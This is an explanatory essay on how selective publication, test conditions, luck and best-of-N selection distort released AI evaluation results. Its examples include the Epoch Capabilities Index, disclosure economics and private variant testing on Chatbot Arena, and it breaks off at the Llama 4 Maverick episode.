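# How far released AI evaluation data can be trusted as evidence of AI progress

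## What AI companies and evaluators release, and what they leave out

AI evaluation means testing an AI system on set tasks and scoring the results. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their models during development and publish some of the results when they release a model, usually in a document called a model report or system card. Outside organisations also run their own tests. Customers, investors, journalists and governments use the published results to judge how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. Most of them never see what is left unpublished, which can include individual answers, test settings, results that nobody wrote up, and models so far used only inside the company.

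### From a task to a trend line

An evaluation starts with a task, which is a single problem with a rule for what counts as success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, calls each attempt at a task a "trial". It uses "transcript" for the attempt's complete record, including the model's reasoning and every tool it used. A grader (a program, a person or another AI model) then marks the attempt. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the task is to repair a reported fault in real open-source software. The grader runs the software's own tests, and the repair succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the others still pass.

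A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The score is usually the share that the model got right. Analysts get a trend line by plotting the scores of successive models against their release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this with its own index of general capability. It found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

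A figure like "14 points a year" leaves out a lot of detail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reports average pass rates, but its evaluations also generate thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that the averages alone can hide important differences.

Developers can test their models before anyone else has access. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists Epoch AI, METR, Apollo Research and RAND among the outside testers, along with two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academics also build and run benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), set out a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data the agency hides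 from them.

### Four layers of a release

A release may contain up to four layers of evidence. The raw results are the transcripts of individual attempts, or at least a pass or fail for each task. The method is an account of how the tests were run, including the choice of tasks, prompts, number of tries and grading. The analysis turns results into estimates, with error margins and comparisons. The conclusion is the claim that people repeat, such as that a new model leads the field in coding.

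Raw results are easy to leave out of a release. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards have included the AECI, the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, therefore had to use values extracted from the plot.

When a score is published without the full method, readers cannot reproduce it. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says that organisations often do not report the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are), so it could not establish which difference mattered.

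The evaluator METR releases some results without analysis. It estimates time horizons, which are the lengths of task, in human working time, that models can complete at a stated success rate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), these estimates now appear on a dedicated page, to which METR had recently added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, among others. A new model's estimate can therefore appear without a paper to interpret it, leaving readers to work out whether it departs from the trend. This omission is fairly harmless because METR also puts its data in a public repository.

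Sometimes an evaluator reports on a study without giving a firm conclusion. In February 2026 METR announced that the spread of AI had caused selection effects in its second study of software developers' productivity, meaning that the people or work studied were no longer typical. It also said it was redesigning the experiment. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust a figure from the study, but no firm figure to replace it.

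The way evaluation data is analyzed deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can reverse the conclusion. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan examines an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the work into five stages and tested both experts and students. The experts did better at all five stages with GPT-4. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one job and that the experts' combined gains were statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which required a significance threshold five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Readers can side with either analysis, but only because OpenAI released enough detail for someone to redo the reasoning.

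Chan judges that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, but that headline claims are often misleading. If this is still true, accurate numbers reported without important context are a bigger concern than invented ones.

### How test conditions change a score

An evaluation score depends on the test and the conditions under which it was run, as well as on the model.

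Prompts are the most familiar test condition. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that four software packages for running GPQA Diamond word the instructions differently and set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could account for that spread because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

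Tools matter much more, at least for agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI also found that some of the companies that host open models return empty or cut-off answers. Unless the evaluator notices, each of these counts as a wrong answer by the model.

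Benchmark scores can also depend on the hardware used. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changed only the computer resources available to it. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest setting and the loosest. This was partly because, under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could kill a program that would otherwise have finished. Generous limits also made the test easier in effect, because the agent could use methods that needed more resources than the strict limits allowed. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the configurations are known to match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's procedure to recalibrate the resources for version 4.0.

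Scores also depend partly on luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of luck by running each task several times, but then they have to choose how to score the results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and gets three independent tries. The chance that at least one try succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both figures are accurate, but pass@3 suits a user who can check the answers and keep a good one, while pass^3 suits a company whose customers expect the agent to work every time.

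The condition that most directly affects the measured pace of progress is the computing budget, the amount of work a model may do before the evaluator stops it. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads or writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so the larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. Outsiders' estimates of how fast AI hacking ability is growing would therefore depend heavily on which budget's results they saw.

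On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, the score of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report capability as a curve over a range of budgets, and use the same range when comparing generations of models.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance for third-party evaluators, also calls for full logs alongside summary scores and a record of the settings that an evaluator tried and discarded. Nine countries and the European Union produced it through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent and transparent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

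### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Another weakness of single benchmarks as a measure of progress is that each can rank models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that models below this range all score 0% and models above it all score 100%, even if some are much better than others. Models improve so quickly that they soon pass through the range.

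The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

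If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at an ECI of 150 it should score 59% and 72%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. This is possible because several models have taken the same benchmarks, and their scores indicate which benchmarks are harder.

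Epoch AI uses a scale with arbitrary units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a range of plausible values.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14 it uses scores that developers reported, though most of these are older tests that are too easy for today's models. When a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. The code is public. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the index's method and that some Google DeepMind staff were co-authors, but says the index belongs to Epoch AI.

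Pooling dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of one odd prompt or one lucky run, but it can't correct for unpublished scores, because the fit uses only the scores that are available. Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, follows the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that AECI values are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

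### Reasons to withhold, and reasons to publish

Evaluators withhold some data to protect their tests. Models learn from text on the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data, and a later model can then recite the answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a case in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of 10 recent ones. Even running a test carries some risk, because the questions go to the developer's servers, where the company could log them. Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep the questions private but publish what the test measures, how the scoring works, and the evidence that the test is valid.

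Epoch AI publishes full logs for several benchmarks, behind a check that keeps out bots. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the models' work on only 10 public questions, so outsiders have to trust the reported results on the rest.

Security is another reason to withhold data, since the transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and an internal benchmark can reveal what a company is training its models to do next. Careful release also takes staff time, because someone has to read the transcripts before they are published. The international network's guide acknowledges that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, but leaves open which of its recommendations they should put first.

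All of these reasons are legitimate, but any of them can also be a convenient excuse. Truong and colleagues point out that topping a leaderboard brings attention and investment, while a poor grade on a safety benchmark may bring a penalty. These incentives can conflict. A high hacking score might impress security software customers but alarm a regulator, so outsiders can't assume that the missing results would all make the model look weaker. Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem with measures of how far AI has automated AI research. The companies are best placed to track this, but competition and worries about regulators and reputation may make them reluctant to share what they find. Third-party evaluators also have interests of their own, particularly if they sell services to the developers whose models they rank.

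These omissions can happen without bad faith. Chan notes that even specialists find it hard to know how well a model performs, and that exaggeration is not necessarily deliberate. But an outside reader usually cannot tell an innocent omission from a strategic one, and has to judge the pace of AI progress from only what was released. Pace is harder to establish than ability at a single moment because it takes at least two measurements. If the tasks, the token budget or the number of tries changed between them and nobody reported it, readers cannot distinguish the effect of that change from an improvement in the model.

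## How to weigh evidence that someone chose to release

Readers can treat a company's choice of which results to publish as evidence too. GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, a short reference page for a forum about reasoning, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports (or opposes) a hypothesis. Such evidence can be highly misleading, but a careful reader can still learn from it. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s while studying why sellers and managers reveal some facts about their products and profits and withhold others.

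### Bayes' rule and the ten coin flips

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. To compare two hypotheses, A and B, the reader multiplies the odds held beforehand by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

The arithmetic is easy, but people often use the wrong inputs when the evidence has been filtered. Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 90% on a test. An excellent model has a 50% chance of scoring that well on any one test, and a mediocre model has a 10% chance. The reader initially considers the two equally likely. If the company ran only this test and would have published any score, the result is five times as likely to come from an excellent model as from a mediocre one, and the probability that the model is excellent rises to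 83%.

Now suppose the company ran 20 independent tests and would have announced a 90% on any of them. A mediocre model gets at least one such score 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and an excellent model almost always does. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.14, and the probability that the model is excellent falls to 53%. The announcement is still true and its wording is the same, but the reader learns almost nothing from it, because a company with a mediocre model would very likely have had a similar score to announce.

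Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on reasoning, makes the point with a coin. The coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and then says that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Working it out for three possible rules gives very different answers:

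| How the speaker chooses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picks flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and reports them whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Picks three of the heads at random and reports those | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the top rule, each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three heads are eight times as likely. Under the middle rule, the listener learns only that there were at least three heads, which happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads but also 70% of the time with one that favours tails. Under the bottom rule, the seven flips the speaker didn't mention must all have been tails, and three heads against seven tails is good evidence that the coin favours tails.

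In the Monty Hall problem, too, whether the contestant should switch doors depends on the host's rule for opening them. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host always opens door 2, wherever the prize is, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide it. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the prize, switching is a mistake.

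When the speaker stops talking, that is evidence too. Replying to a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer", who says only true things but is paid to argue for one side. The listener's belief should rise with each good point, since the arguer might have had none, and then drop suddenly when the arguer finishes and no more points are coming. In the coin example, if the speaker is reporting every head in no particular order, the listener's belief should be at 59% after three heads and fall to 6% on learning that there are no others. Someone reading a company's list of results is in a similar position, but few readers revise their opinion of a model when they reach the end.

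A weak argument can push a listener away from its conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats arguments as random draws from a bell curve whose middle the listener is trying to estimate. A draw below the current estimate normally pulls the estimate down, but it can push the estimate up if the listener takes into account that someone has held back some of the draws. So a sceptic who hears a weak case for a model's abilities, from people who had every reason to present their best one, may be right to become more sceptical.

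Selective release doesn't justify ignoring published results. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns that people can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the strongest points on both sides has no reason to suppose that a one-sided argument hides new ones, and still has to deal with the facts in it. Selection also weakens some claims much less than others. If a company publishes the full transcript of its model fixing a difficult bug, the transcript shows that the model can fix that bug, however many failures the company left out. But it is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds.

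Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing both sides, on the theory that someone always has a motive to present each fact. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as having one curious investigator when a question has only two sides, but that many questions have more. AI companies provide some of this check on each other, because each has good reason to publish comparisons that a rival left out. They are less likely to correct each other where their interests coincide, such as on whether the whole field is advancing quickly.

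### The unravelling argument

So far the reader has had to guess the sender's rule. Economists try to derive it from what the sender wants. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) conclude that, under certain conditions, a seller who knows that a product is bad cannot hide this by saying nothing and hoping buyers will assume that the product is average.

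Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller is silent, buyers pay 50. A seller whose product is worth 80 can earn more by proving it, and so can every other seller above 50. Once they have done so, buyers can work out that the sellers who are still silent lie between 0 and 50, and they pay those sellers 25. Now every seller above 25 gains by speaking up. The price paid to silent sellers falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only sellers below 1 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. Fully rational buyers and sellers would foresee the whole sequence, so buyers would treat silence as a zero from the start.

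Grossman gives the example of a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. In general, buyers should assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller said. Similarly, Milgrom concludes that when a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer may suspect that it doesn't exceed it by much. A careful reader would apply the same reasoning when an AI company reports a score of "over 80%" but could have given the exact figure.

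In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will leave buyers with an estimate below the true quality. Rational buyers' estimates are right on average across all sellers, so if none is too low, none can be too high either. Every estimate therefore equals the true quality, which means every seller has revealed all that matters for judging it.

The result depends on several conditions:

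- The seller does not lie, and buyers can check what it says.
- Disclosing and checking cost nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers reason about why the seller might be silent.
- The seller always wants buyers to think that quality is higher.

AI evaluation meets some of these conditions better than others. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, at least roughly, on a public model but not on an unreleased one. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A company's claim that a model is its "most capable yet" is closer to the doctor's claim. The last condition may fail for tests of hacking ability, where a company can have reasons to play down a high score.

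Disclosure costs weaken this conclusion but don't overturn it. If disclosure costs a seller the equivalent of 10 points, a seller with quality 20 gets 10 by disclosing (20 minus the cost) and 10 by staying silent (the average of everyone from 0 to 20). Every seller below 20 therefore stays silent, and buyers should value silence at 10 instead of 0. When disclosure is too expensive, Grossman shows that a warranty can replace it, because a seller of unreliable goods would have to pay out too often. Letting customers try a model before they commit to it has a similar effect, since they can find its faults themselves.

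Grossman infers that if disclosure costs nothing, a law requiring it adds nothing. But he advises "extreme caution" about extending this to cases where disclosure costs something, and he accepts that such a law appears to help when buyers have no idea what to ask. Outsiders who want to know about a company's internal tests are often in that position, because they can't notice that a result is missing unless they know the test exists.

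Milgrom considers another case that resembles a model launch. The salesman knows N facts about the product, but the buyer has the time or ability to take in only k. The salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This works well enough if the buyer knows N, since eight good results are impressive if there were ten in total but may be nothing special if there were a hundred. Milgrom suggests, but does not explore, a version in which the buyer cannot verify N. For AI evaluations, N is the total number of results the company could have reported, which companies seldom publish.

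### When there may be no result to hide

Silence is weaker evidence of bad news if the company might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so managers can withhold bad news without revealing that they have any.

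*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) models a manager who learns the firm's value with probability q and discloses it only if it is above a threshold t. Investors also assign the value t to a firm that discloses nothing, so a manager who learns that the firm is worth exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and not disclosing.

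To apply this to a test result, let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that the company has a result. Silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1 − q there is no result, and average quality is 1/2. With probability qt there is a result below the threshold, and average quality is t/2. Setting the combined average equal to t gives

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt] = t

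which rearranges to

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The solution simplifies to t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). In the same model, the chance that a silent company is hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Probability that a result exists (q) | Threshold, and average quality given silence (t) | Chance that a silent company is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
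| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Let 0 and 1 be the worst and best results that the reader thought possible beforehand. If there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test, a missing result is only mildly bad news, and the reader's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.41. If the company almost certainly ran the test, the estimate should fall close to the bottom of the range. For example, suppose a company has reported a benchmark for each of its last five models, and everyone expects the sixth to score between 70% and 90%, but the launch document leaves the benchmark out. If there is a 99% chance that the company ran it, the reader's best estimate should drop from 80% to about 72%. That is a meaningful change, but it is far from enough to conclude that the model failed.

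The theory assumes that the market already knows q, the probability that the company has a result to disclose. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that Dye does not explain how the market learned it. Readers of AI evaluations usually have to estimate it. It is high for a cheap, popular benchmark that the company has used before. For an obscure benchmark that an academic group published last month, q is low, so a missing score means very little.

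Readers are even less likely to know which threshold a company uses, but t is the lowest score they should expect from a silent company, whatever its threshold. At q = 0.9, for example, t is 0.24. Readers should expect about 0.30 from a silent company that hides everything below 0.5, and about 0.29 from one that hides only results below 0.1. A reader who assumes 0.24 is therefore as suspicious as is justified under the model, provided that the company is hiding its low results and not its high ones.

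Legitimate reasons for secrecy make silence harder to interpret. Suppose the company ran the test with 99% probability, but one result in five has to stay private for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a security restriction. If outsiders can't tell when the restriction applies, the effect is the same as lowering q to 0.79. The threshold for publishing rises from 0.09 to 0.31. Companies with results between those two values would otherwise have published them, but can now keep quiet and let readers suppose security was the reason. A company that wants to avoid this suspicion can state which tests it ran and why it is withholding each result, ideally before it knows the scores.

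### Whether people are suspicious enough

These models describe how a reader should reason, but unravelling also depends on how people actually reason. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in laboratory experiments, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. The experimenters recorded what both sides did and what they said they believed about each other.

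Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld something, and their stated beliefs suggest that they misjudged what the withholding meant. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and correlated closely with how much the senders withheld.

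A small change to the earlier example shows how this kind of trust misleads buyers. Quality again runs from 0 to 100 and every seller knows its own, but buyers now treat silence as a 40 instead of a 0. Every seller below 40 therefore stays silent. Their true average is 20, so buyers overestimate them by 20 points on average. Whatever quality buyers assume for silent sellers, the sellers who choose silence will average half of it.

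Buyers who keep discovering the truth can halve their guess each time until sellers have little left to hide. This may be why Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism specifically "in the absence of repeated feedback". Readers of AI evaluations get such feedback unevenly. When a company leaves a benchmark out of a launch, outsiders can often run it on the public model within weeks, so attentive readers learn what the omission meant. But readers may never find out what a company left out of its account of an unreleased model or an internal experiment, which makes it hard to learn how suspicious to be.

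### The best of several tries

Even if every published score is accurate, choosing the highest of several will usually exaggerate the model's ability. Each score reflects both ability and luck, and the highest score probably benefited from good luck. Milgrom discusses the same problem in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under a piece of land, and each estimate is right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to win the auction, so winners find they have overestimated the oil. A rational bidder lowers its bid to allow for this.

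The size of the exaggeration depends on the number of tries. If N versions of a model are equally good and the noise in their scores is independent and follows a bell curve, the highest score will on average be too high by

- 0.85 standard deviations for N = 3
- 1.5 standard deviations for N = 10
- 2.0 standard deviations for N = 27.

If the standard deviation of a score is 2 percentage points, the best of 3 tries overstates ability by 1.7 points, the best of 10 by 3.1 and the best of 27 by 4. Meta tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before a launch. Each extra try adds less to the overstatement, so a reader who knows only that there were "a few dozen" tries can still make a reasonable correction. A reader who doesn't know whether there was one try or thirty can't, because the overstatement could be anywhere from zero to about 4 points, a range larger than many of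 the leads that companies advertise.

Testing many versions of a model is a legitimate way to find the best one, and developers train several versions for that purpose. When the versions differ in ability, choosing the top scorer tends to give users a better model as well as a score inflated by luck. Suppose that ten versions differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the noise in each score has the same standard deviation. On average, the top score will be about 4.4 points above the mean of all versions, and half of that gain will be real and half luck. If the noise were smaller, a larger share of the gain would be real.

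If the developer picks the highest-scoring version and tests it again with fresh noise, the 2.2 points of luck disappear and the 2.2 points of real improvement remain. Publishing the second score would remove the exaggeration and keep the benefit of choosing. The developer could also publish every version's score, which would let readers make the correction themselves.

Ideally, the repeat test should use new questions. A developer that keeps choosing whichever version does best on one benchmark may end up with a model that is good at that benchmark's particular questions and little better at anything else. Repeats on the same questions will still show the improvement, because it isn't luck, but it won't carry over to the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

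### The file-drawer problem

Published results can be a skewed selection even when nobody means to mislead and no one person chooses what to release. Suppose 20 research groups independently test a training method that does nothing, each using the usual standard under which a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one group gets a positive result is 64%. If one group does and publishes it, while the other 19 move on to something more promising, readers will see one successful experiment and no failures. Researchers call this the file-drawer problem because the unpublished results stay in file drawers.

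Each group in this example acted reasonably, with no intent to deceive, and the group that published may not know that the others exist. This makes the problem harder than the one Grossman and Milgrom studied, where buyers could direct their suspicion at a seller who knew the truth. Here no one knows how many groups there were, and readers can't treat the other groups' silence as bad news because they had no reason to expect to hear from them.

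Some results also go unpublished because they are dull rather than unfavourable. A finding that a new model behaves much like the last one is useful for measuring progress but makes a poor headline. A test in which a model does something alarming will attract more attention than ten in which it does nothing unusual. The file-drawer problem can therefore exaggerate AI's dangers as well as its abilities, and readers should consider what people in the field find interesting as well as what the companies would like them to believe.

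### When selection distorts the trend

Published scores can show the right rate of progress even if every score is wrong. Suppose a model family's true scores in three successive years are 50, 60 and 70, and the company always publishes scores that are 3 points too high. Readers see 53, 63 and 73. They overestimate each model but get the rate of progress right, at 10 points a year, because the bias cancels when they subtract one year's score from another's.

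Comparing published scores from different years gives the wrong rate of progress if the selection bias changes. Suppose a company's true scores are 50, 60 and 70 over three years, and it publishes the best of 3 tries in the first year, the best of 10 in the second and the best of 27 in the third. With noise of 2 points, the published scores will average 51.7, 63.1 and 74, and progress will appear to be just over 11 points a year instead of 10. That error is tolerable, but if true progress were only 2 points a year, the same change in testing would make it look like more than 3. Growing selection is most misleading when progress is slow, which is also when a company has most reason to try harder for a good score.

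Publishing only record scores can make models seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose a company tests ten equally good models one after another, and their scores differ only by chance. If it publishes only the scores that beat its previous record, it will publish about three on average, counting the first, each higher than the last. Chance records become rarer as more models are tested, though, so a long run of frequent records is hard to explain by luck alone.

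A constant bias in benchmark scores is an error of the same number of points each time. For time horizons, it is an error of the same percentage, because analysts usually measure how long horizons take to double. If every published horizon is 50% too long, the doubling time is still correct. But if every one is 30 minutes too long, progress looks slower than it was, because the error quadruples an early model's true horizon of 10 minutes and adds only 5% to a later model's true horizon of 10 hours.

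A company can also hide progress by delaying its release. If it always releases models three months after it starts using them internally, the public trend runs three months late but has the right slope. But if the delay gradually grows from three months to nine over two years, the public sees only 18 months of progress in that time and underestimates the pace by a quarter. If the delay then shrinks, the public trend speeds up even though the pace inside the company hasn't changed. To measure the pace of progress, outsiders therefore need to know when each model was first used internally, as well as when it was released.

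## Chatbot Arena and the scores that were never published

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking the public to vote on their answers. University researchers launched it in 2023, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. By 2025 its leaderboard had become the standard ranking of chatbots. Some companies were privately testing many versions of a model on the site and publishing the score of only one, so readers could not see how many versions had been tested to get each score.

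### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types in a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and then learns which models they were. Visitors write their own questions, so memorising answers helps a model less than it would on a fixed benchmark.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives every AI model a strength β, chosen to fit the votes, so that

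probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. The site then multiplies β by about 174 and adds 1,000, which gives scores that look like chess ratings. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and a model that scores 7 points above another should win 51%.

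Each rating is also partly luck, because it is based on a limited number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the standard error as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponents are evenly matched. After 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.

### The private variants

Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records covering about 2 million votes and 243 public models from 42 providers. These records left out the private tests, so the researchers looked for those with a program that entered 5,864 contests on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. This did not affect the rankings, because the site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.

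The program traced 64 private models to a provider and found another 14 that it could not trace. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none.

These counts are approximate. Models sometimes misstate who made them, and the three months included a big Meta launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. But nobody disputes that private testing was common. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025), a celebratory post, reports more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

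Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. They could count the variants Meta tested but couldn't measure how much higher the published score was than the others, so they estimated the benefit of choosing which score to publish in two other ways.

The first was a simulation in which a company tests many variants and publishes the highest score. The paper's summary of the results puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, since more variants should mean a larger gain. The size of the gain depends mostly on how much the variants are assumed to differ in true quality, and the researchers had no data on that for Meta.

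The second was a live experiment in March 2025. The researchers entered the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling LMArena they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Even two tries can therefore gain a developer several places in the crowded middle of the table, though this is weak evidence of how much 27 tries helped near the top.

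### Who got the voting data

A company whose model competes in a contest also sees the visitor's question and can train on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all such data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Private variants contributed to the imbalance because each one brings in more questions. The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled contests, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired.

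To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, both copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without. Training on Arena data seems to have made the model better at Arena questions without making it more capable in general.

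### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed the ranked model was a version "optimized for conversationality". People could only download a different version.

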